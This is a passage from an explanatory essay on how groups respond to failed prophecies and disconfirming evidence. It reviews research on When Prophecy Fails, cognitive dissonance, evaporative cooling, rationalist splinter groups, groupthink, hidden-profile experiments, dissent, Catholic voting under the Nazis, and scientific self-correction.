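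Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, but it could also be a reinterpretation. In the same magazine, Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. The group also had other reasons to break up, because Martin was afraid of being sent to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. It is therefore hard to know how the failed prophecy alone would have affected the group. The evidence that members were recruiting before the prophecy failed is much stronger, and it is enough to undermine the book's main claim.

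The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers treated the psychologist Riecken as an important spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead described how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message cancelling the flood. The night's best evidence of renewed faith therefore came from Laughead while he was reassuring Riecken, and from Martin just after Riecken had reassured her.

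One paid observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream about being rescued from a flood and faked messages from extraterrestrials. She and a colleague also interfered with a child welfare investigation of the Laugheads. Martin cited the unexplained arrival of Williams and the colleague as confirmation of her teachings. Their arrival would have been reasonable evidence if the two had been what they claimed to be.

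### What remains of cognitive dissonance

The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes one of the few direct replies to Kelly. The historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that *When Prophecy Fails* set a stricter standard. The book says that events refuted the Millerites, a nineteenth-century Christian movement, but doesn't suggest that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, continuing to believe in UFOs doesn't count as continuing to believe in Martin's flood.

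In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory. They argue that it rests on thousands of later experiments, and that it never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failure or stays stronger for ever. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theory depends on Martin's group, but a weaker defence of *When Prophecy Fails*, which claimed that her committed followers met all five conditions.

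Some of the experimental evidence for dissonance is also weaker than it was. In a standard test, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel they chose to write it should feel more dissonance than those who had to, and so should change their opinion more. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Those given a choice did not change their opinions more than those given none. People who wrote against their own opinion did end up somewhat closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral, but thinking up the arguments, rather than dissonance, may have persuaded them.

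People may well rationalise their sacrifices, and Laughead seems to be doing so in his speech. But neither the laboratory results nor Martin's group shows that believers typically respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting. Researchers had reason to doubt this by 1962, when Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a group that did not recruit after its prophecy failed. Psychologists and historians still cited Martin's followers for decades as a classic case of people who ignored the evidence.

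### Do groups survive failed prophecies?

Even scholars who doubted the claim about recruiting usually accepted that groups survive failed prophecies. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, a review of such groups, Melton (1985) argued that a prediction is rarely the main thing holding a group together. Members also share a wider set of beliefs, rituals and friendships, which they can rely on when the predicted date passes.

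Melton described two common responses to a failed prophecy. One is to decide that the event happened invisibly, which he called spiritualisation. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would give birth to a holy child. Several doctors said she was pregnant, but no child came and she soon died. A follower, George Turner, explained that God had taken the child to heaven from the womb, and most of her followers stayed. Setting a new date proved riskier than claiming an invisible event. Turner later predicted that the child would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when that date passed too.

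The other response is for members to gather and reassure each other. The group that Hardyck and Braden studied had expected a nuclear war, and about 135 members spent 42 days in underground shelters. A few hours after they came out, their leader asked whether they had "victory", and they all answered yes. They later decided that God had been testing their faith.

Lorne Dawson reached a similar conclusion about survival in a 1999 review, but he warned against relying too much on Martin's group, where many of the apparent believers were researchers. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) argues that both reviews were wrong and that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

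Part of his argument concerns survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. Suppose 100 groups each make a prophecy that fails, and 20 of the groups survive. If scholars find 18 of the survivors but only 8 of the 80 that collapsed, 69% of the cases they know about will be survivors.

Kelly also rechecked the cases and found that, of the five groups Melton presented as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one suffered severe losses and the fate of another could not be verified. Both reviews had counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson had also counted a Canadian group that, according to the source he used, no longer existed.

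This is a serious problem for the claim that groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but the case studies are too few and too uneven to show how often groups collapse. Small groups often break up anyway, and most flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s were short-lived. To find out whether a failed prophecy makes a breakup more likely, we would need to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups that never made any.

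Whether a movement seems to have survived a failed prophecy also depends on when one checks. William Miller's followers, perhaps 50,000 people, expected Christ to return in 1844. When he didn't, one of them, Hiram Edson, concluded that Christ had instead entered a new part of the heavenly temple on the expected day. A few years later, the movement appeared to have collapsed. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which adopted Edson's idea, had only about 3,500 members when it was organised in 1863, but it now has millions.

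Kelly does find a pattern in which groups last. Those that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on personal revelation or a leader's psychic powers. One possible reason is that a believer can blame the person who interpreted the Bible. Suppose two believers each start out 90% sure that their source is sound:

| | Date calculated from scripture | Date revealed to a psychic |
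|---|---|---|
| The source is sound and the date is right | 60% | 85% |
| The source is sound but someone misread it | 30% | 5% |
| The source is worthless | 10% | 10% |
| **Trust in the source after the date passes** | **75%** | **33%** |

The failure rules out the first row, and each believer has to divide their confidence between the other two in the same proportions as before. The first believer should still trust scripture, because he always thought a mistake in the calculation was quite likely. The second should conclude that the psychic is very probably worthless. Keeping faith after a failed prophecy can therefore be consistent with Bayes' rule. But if believers decide that the event took place invisibly, no later observation can count against their belief.

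### When the doubters leave first

A group's average confidence can rise after a failure even if every member becomes less confident, because the members with the most doubts leave. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares this to cooling a gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

Suppose a group of five has just seen a prophecy fail:

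| | Members' confidence in the teaching | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 95%, 85%, 80%, 50%, 40% | 70% |
| Each loses ten points | 85%, 75%, 70%, 40%, 30% | 60% |
| The two doubters leave | 85%, 75%, 70% | 77% |

All three remaining members lost confidence, though an outsider who compares the averages might think the failure had strengthened people's faith. The three may regain their confidence, because they no longer hear the two people most likely to disagree, and discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. The member at 70% used to be in the middle of the group and is now its biggest doubter. If she leaves next, the average rises to 80%. Yudkowsky therefore advises groups to be slow to expel dissenters.

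The arithmetic is sound, but *When Prophecy Fails*, an example in the original essay, doesn't fit it. Some of Martin's less committed followers did leave early, but no stronger group remained. Yudkowsky's other examples are the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who split over her affair with a colleague, and a mailing list that moved to the political left after most of its libertarians quit. Both fit the idea, but he offers no measurements of what anyone believed before and after. The idea is older than his essay, and a reader's comment on *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs: Current Example* credits the political scientist Russell Hardin with proposing it first.

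Better evidence comes from online communities. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active, but in the pro-Trump group, users' posts became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. The same users changed, so the shift can't all be due to moderates leaving. To test evaporative cooling properly, researchers would have to measure members' beliefs before a shock, then follow both those who leave and those who stay.

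### Groups devoted to clear thinking

Yudkowsky's essay belongs to the Sequences, a series that brought together the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason better and act on their conclusions. Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that about half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have formed around it, even though rationalists would seem less likely than most people to join a cult. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups.

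The groups differed widely. Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Some of its researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later, many began to take the occult seriously. Brennan links another group, the Zizians, to six violent deaths, and argues that they acted on an obscure version of decision theory on which the right response to a threat is always to escalate.

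Part of the explanation is who joins. The Sequences seem to promise that learning to think well can solve a person's problems and help them save the world. This appeals most to people with serious problems, who may also have nowhere else to go if a group mistreats them. But vulnerability alone doesn't explain what happened. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he lived in a shared house whose members were equally earnest about their cause, but he learned useful skills there and became more stable.

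Distrust of ordinary experts can also leave people more dependent on unusual ones. Someone may correctly conclude that experts are often wrong, realise that she can't do better alone, and look for a person who seems to have worked everything out. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

Rationalists also admire people who act on their beliefs, even if it means breaking rules. Most people who profess strange beliefs don't act on them, as Mercier found with the pizzeria rumour, and this limits the damage. Someone who acts on every conclusion loses that protection. Acting on long arguments is especially risky. If each of an argument's ten steps is 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 35% chance of being right (0.9¹⁰). The danger grows when the stakes seem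 enormous. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless someone prevents it, and some of Brennan's interviewees said such stakes could be used to justify almost anything.

The kind of work a group did also mattered. The Leverage teams that did practical work, such as developing a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier than those that spent up to ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. Programmers find out that something is wrong when their program doesn't run, but a theory about a colleague's hidden motives is hard to disprove through conversation, especially if her objections are treated as further evidence of those motives.

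Isolation then removed other checks. Leverage researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals and therapy. Teams kept their research secret even from each other, so healthier teams couldn't correct the rest. In another group, Black Lotus, the leader responded to objections by consulting several followers and sending one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If each follower has a 25% chance of siding with him and he asks four, there is a 68% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.75⁴), and the objector never hears from the other three.

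Skill in reasoning doesn't help much against this, because the objector can reason well about what she hears and still be misled by missing information. However, Brennan's interviewees thought that the beliefs themselves did more harm than the isolation. One man accused of killing a witness against the Zizians seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog.

Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form more of these groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they don't, and that their groups attract more attention only because their reasons are so unusual. Brennan's account is more useful for comparing groups within the community, because those groups shared many ideas but turned out very differently.

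Outsiders caused some of the isolation. Leverage researchers who went to rationalist parties often had to defend or apologise for their organisation, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Brennan advises people with a friend in such a group to keep seeing that friend and talk about ordinary things, without attacking the group or making the friend defend it.

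## What separates groups that correct their errors from groups that keep them?

Only some of the groups Brennan compared noticed when things were going wrong. The best-known explanation for such differences is groupthink, the theory that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining what they are agreeing to.

### Is cohesion the problem?

The psychologist Irving Janis set out his theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), basing it mainly on disasters in American foreign policy. One was the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which about 1,400 US-backed Cuban exiles landed in Cuba and were defeated within three days. President Kennedy's advisers were able people who respected one another. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had written memos against the plan but said little at the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Kennedy also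 took voice votes, according to OpenTextBC's *Group Decision Making*, so advisers had to voice any disagreement in front of everyone.

Janis thought cohesion led to groupthink only when combined with other conditions, such as isolation from outside advice, a leader who made his preference known early, or great stress. Many of the same advisers did much better during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than they had in planning the Bay of Pigs invasion 18 months earlier. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings and told his advisers to challenge one another. As far as we know, they were no less attached to each other than before.

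These cases are weak evidence, because Janis knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for signs of groupthink. Finding that four in five groups that blunder are cohesive would mean little if four in five successful groups were too. In his 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, James Esser says the historical cases served mainly to develop the theory. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records released later and argued that Kennedy's worry about looking weak explained the decision better than a wish for harmony.

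Experiments don't show that cohesion generally harms group decisions. Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the available tests and found no significant overall effect, though cohesive groups did worse under some conditions. In a 1984 experiment, *Groupthink*, moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions, and highly cohesive groups without good procedures tended to make the worst. But the researchers found this pattern only after redefining which groups counted as cohesive, so the evidence for it is tentative.

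In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Marlene Turner and her co-workers did produce poor decisions in the laboratory, by using group labels to make people feel they belonged together and threatening their self-esteem. In a later experiment, groups under the same pressures did better if they had an excuse ready in case they failed. The researchers concluded that the members had been protecting a good image of their group. If so, the harm comes when finding a mistake makes the group look bad.

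### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also go wrong when nobody is afraid to speak. The hidden-profile experiments, in which each member holds different facts, show how. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The full file listed ten facts about each candidate, but each student saw only six of them:

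| Candidate | In the full file | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |
| C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |

All three students saw the same four good points about A, but each saw a different two of the six bad ones. For C, each student saw two good points that the others didn't. C is clearly the best candidate. Of people who read the full file, 87% chose C, compared with only 11% of those who read one student's share. If three people who had each read one share simply voted, C would win a majority about 3% of the time.

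Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked each student for a preference, then used the answers to put together groups that agreed or disagreed. They told every group that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The 135 groups in the analysis had to reach a unanimous decision:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
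| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had the full file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Nobody in the second row's groups was right to begin with. They did better mainly because they talked more. Groups with some disagreement discussed the candidates for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed took 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, found they were the same, and stopped. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

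The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and about three quarters of the groups in the second row still got it wrong. In the first hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, groups designed to disagree did no better than other groups, although the design did not reliably create disagreement. The 62% is also hard to interpret, because a student who preferred C despite such misleading information may have been unusually perceptive.

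Members who agree at the start need a reason to keep talking, and a group norm can supply one. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir tested this in *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001). Some groups first made a poster together, which encouraged a norm of consensus, while others debated an unpopular proposal, which encouraged a norm of criticism. All the groups then worked on a hidden-profile problem.

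Groups made better decisions under a norm of criticism than under a norm of consensus. Groups with a consensus norm valued facts everyone already knew more highly, and this predicted how well they decided. The norms made no difference when people decided alone, so the earlier task had not simply made them more careful thinkers. These results fit self-categorisation theory, because members who conform to a norm of criticism speak up.

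### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive, favoured a low figure, and learned that two others agreed. In some groups a third person, B, argued for a high figure. Participants believed either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Nemeth had written B's arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

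Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, while real dissent led to more original thinking. Real dissent also did better in a follow-up that measured solutions instead of thoughts. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that it is hard to argue with someone who is only pretending.

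There may also be a sensible reason for the difference. A devil's advocate would object to any plan, so his objection alone is no evidence against this one. An objection from a colleague who usually supports such plans is evidence that something is wrong, even before she gives her reasons. But this doesn't justify ignoring a good argument because of who makes it.

An appointed critic still seems to be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions, though they caution that the orderly procedure may have helped more than the disagreement. A leader who wants real dissent, which can't be assigned, can invite people who already disagree and withhold her opinion until they have spoken. Even a dissenter who is wrong may be useful, since Asch found that participants conformed less when one other person broke with the majority.

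### Who speaks up, and who gets a hearing

The psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model distinguishes dissent, which is challenging a norm to change it, from disengagement, which is drifting away. According to the model, strongly committed members usually conform, but they dissent when they think a norm is harming the group. For example, if two members of a church notice that money is missing from its accounts, the model predicts that the one who has belonged for thirty years would bring it up at the next meeting, while the one who rarely attends would stop going.

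In Packer's experiments, strongly identified members became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could hurt their group, but not after thinking about how it could hurt individuals. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) later examined people who break workplace rules for the good of their organisation. Stronger identification with the organisation predicted more of this rule-breaking only among people who saw a conflict between its norms and their own standards. Among working adults, the conflict also had to make them uncomfortable. The 2017 findings are correlations, so they don't prove that commitment causes dissent, but they count against the idea that loyal members always conform.

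Cohesion can therefore help a group correct itself, because members who are unwilling to leave have a reason to fix what is wrong. But the model requires members to see the harm, and people who have sacrificed as much for a group as Laughead did have strong reasons not to see it. Other members may also treat those who speak up as traitors. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) examines this problem among people who dissent from their own political party.

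Groups are more likely to listen to criticism from insiders than from outsiders. *Rules of engagement* recounts a finding by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues that people accepted praise of their group equally well from anyone, but reacted more defensively to criticism when it came from an outsider. Some caution is reasonable, because an outsider who criticises a group may be hostile or ill-informed. But when the outsider is right, a group that listens only to insiders has to wait for one of them to make the same criticism.

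Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the classic experiments were too small. Their larger, preregistered experiment confirmed the effect, which was even stronger among bystanders who belonged to neither group and so had nothing of their own to defend. Part of the reaction thus seems to come from a general feeling that people shouldn't criticise other people's groups.

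Tarrant and Campbell (2007), in *Responses to Within-Group Criticism*, found that people reacted worse to a critic from their own group who had previously broken its norms. This makes it harder for habitual dissenters to persuade the group. For example, a nurse who always follows procedure may persuade her ward that one rule is dangerous, while a colleague who has ignored a dozen rules may fail with the same complaint.

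### Catholic voters and the Nazi party

If members mostly follow trusted insiders, a lot depends on what those insiders tell them. In Germany in the early 1930s, for example, Catholic bishops had condemned Nazism. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017), in *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?*, report that a constituency's religious make-up explained more of the variation in Nazi support than all the other available information combined. They estimate that in November 1932, when the party won about 33% of the vote nationally, its share would have been 19 to 28 percentage points lower in an entirely Catholic constituency than in one with no Catholics.

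Catholic areas also differed from Protestant ones in other ways, such as how people earned their living. To account for these differences, Spenkuch and Tillmann's 2014 working paper, *Elite Influence?*, uses a 1555 peace treaty that let German princes choose the religion of their territories. Those choices still largely determined where Catholics lived in 1932, and conditions during the Great Depression could not have influenced them. However, four centuries of Catholicism may have changed a region in many ways besides making people listen to bishops. Catholics also had their own party, the Centre Party.

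The better evidence about leaders comes from priests who ignored their bishops and openly sympathised with the Nazis. Where one of these "brown priests" worked, Catholics and Protestants voted much more alike. A priest may have dared to support the Nazis because his parishioners already did, so he may not have caused all of the difference. But being Catholic can't explain it, because the comparison is between Catholics who lived near such a priest and Catholics who didn't.

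In March 1933 the bishops withdrew their general warnings against the Nazi Party, and Catholic voters' resistance to it then collapsed. This is weaker evidence of the bishops' influence, because Hitler was already in power and later votes were not free.

Most parishioners had probably not studied the Nazi programme more carefully than their Protestant neighbours. They relied on the judgement of a few leaders, which was sound until the leaders changed it. But the clergy's influence had limits. Spenkuch and Tillmann found that the clergy failed to turn Catholics against the radical left. Perhaps the Catholics most drawn to communism had already stopped listening to priests.

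### Opponents who share rules

Wikipedia's editors often have no leader they all trust, and on political topics they may dislike each other's views. In a 2019 paper, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analyzed more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from whether the editor had contributed more to articles on liberal or conservative topics. Articles by teams that combined committed editors from both sides had higher quality than articles by one-sided teams or teams of moderates.

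The discussion pages suggest why. Polarised teams argued for longer, kept more to the substance of the article, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, which require editors to cite reliable sources and write from a neutral point of view. A conservative who wants to remove a sentence has to show that the source doesn't support it, rather than just call it liberal propaganda. Her opponent then has a motive to find a better source.

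The result is limited because Shi and colleagues measured quality with an automated score based on features such as an article's structure and references, which a false article can also have. Editors also choose what to work on, so good articles may attract a wider range of people. Those who can't bear arguing with the other side presumably give up, so the opponents who remain are unusually patient. Participants in the Facebook and Twitter experiments, by contrast, had no shared article to finish and no rules for settling a dispute.

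### Are people without a group better off?

Even if groups can mislead their members, research on loneliness and conspiracy theories doesn't support the idea that people with weaker ties think more clearly, though it doesn't show that isolation does much harm either.

The longest-running evidence comes from Norway, where 2,215 people were surveyed from 1992, when most were teenagers, to 2020. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who had been lonelier as teenagers, or had become lonelier since, were somewhat more inclined in their forties to see conspiracies behind events. This remained true when the researchers took depression and anxiety into account. But nobody had asked the teenagers about conspiracies in 1992, so some of them may have become lonely because their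 suspicions put people off.

Surveys that repeatedly measure belonging and conspiracy belief can test which changes first. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, followed 55,269 New Zealanders over four years. When someone's sense of belonging fell by one point on a seven-point scale, their belief that official accounts often hide the truth was about 0.02 points higher a year later, a difference too small to matter much in practice. This belief also rose slightly after people came to feel that their lives had more meaning, which doesn't fit the idea that people turn to conspiracy theories to make up for unmet psychological needs.

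Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025), in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, found no such effect in Germany and Austria. Lonelier people did believe more conspiracy theories, but a rise in either loneliness or belief did not predict a later rise in the other. Something else may cause both, such as poverty, mild paranoia or distrust of other people. *Mind in Doubt and Isolated Soul* (2026) followed 1,218 people and found that distrust of other people and belief in Covid conspiracies predicted each other over time. Once the researchers accounted for this, loneliness and exclusion predicted nothing more.

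Experimental results are also mixed. Bertlich and colleagues describe one experiment in which people became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories after others deliberately excluded them, and another in which remembering a lonely time had no such effect. Being excluded may matter more than feeling lonely. *Reasons to Believe* (2024), a review of 279 studies by Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.16 between unmet social needs and conspiracy belief, which would account for less than 3% of the variation in belief between people. The link was weaker in experiments. The 0.16 figure also covers social needs other than company, such as the wish to feel superior.

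Conspiracy belief is also an imperfect measure of error, because it is reasonable in some countries to believe that authorities often hide the truth.

People who lack a group may also be easier for a new one to recruit. Becker and Voth (2023), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, found more support for the Nazis in places where Christianity had shallow roots. They argue that the party, with its rituals and its promise of redemption, worked as a substitute religion. Like the evidence on the Catholic vote, this finding compares places, so it can't show that the individuals who lacked a church were the ones who joined. But it suggests that weakening one loyalty may lead people to another instead of to independent thought.

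### Taking pride in a method

Some people propose, as a compromise, that members build their identity on how they find things out instead of on what they believe. Imagine two birdwatching societies, one whose members are proud of identifying birds carefully and another whose members came together because they believe that a supposedly extinct woodpecker survives. If a member shows that a famous photograph of the woodpecker is really of a common species, she has done what a good member does in the first society, but she looks like a traitor in the second, as Tooby warned.

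In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described norms that he thought held science together. They included judging claims regardless of who makes them, sharing results, and "organized skepticism", which means examining every claim before accepting it. If scientists identify with these norms, correcting a colleague is a way of being loyal to science.

Some evidence suggests that scientific fields can find and correct their own errors. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about half a century after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, but after new evidence came from the sea floor in the 1960s, most of them accepted within a decade or so that continents move. In 2015 a large team of psychologists published results that were embarrassing for their own field. They repeated 100 published psychology experiments and got a statistically significant result in only 36% of them, compared with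 97% of the originals.

The same cases also show how long errors can last among people who value scepticism. Scientists have careers, friends and favourite theories too. When Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, he found that some of the most stubborn defenders of a theory were considered among the best scientists by their colleagues. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After these deaths, researchers who had never worked with the eminent scientist published about 8% more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently they had been reluctant to enter the field while its leading figure was alive.

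A method can also become a mark of membership. The rationalist groups that Brennan described took pride in clear thinking, and some of them still ended up with very strange beliefs. Any group can claim to follow the evidence, and one that is sure it does may conclude that its critics don't. The method itself may also be faulty, as when psychologists ran experiments that were too small and trusted the results because this was standard practice in their field.

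The proposal is more promising if the pride attaches to practices that others can check, such as publishing one's data, citing a source, or recording a forecast before the event. The successful forecasting teams had this advantage because the organisers regularly published their scores. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who identify with a method give up false beliefs sooner. The experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir comes closest, but their groups were together only briefly and had no cherished belief to give up. A harder test would establish a norm of criticism in lasting groups, wait until they had publicly committed to a conclusion, and then show them it was wrong.
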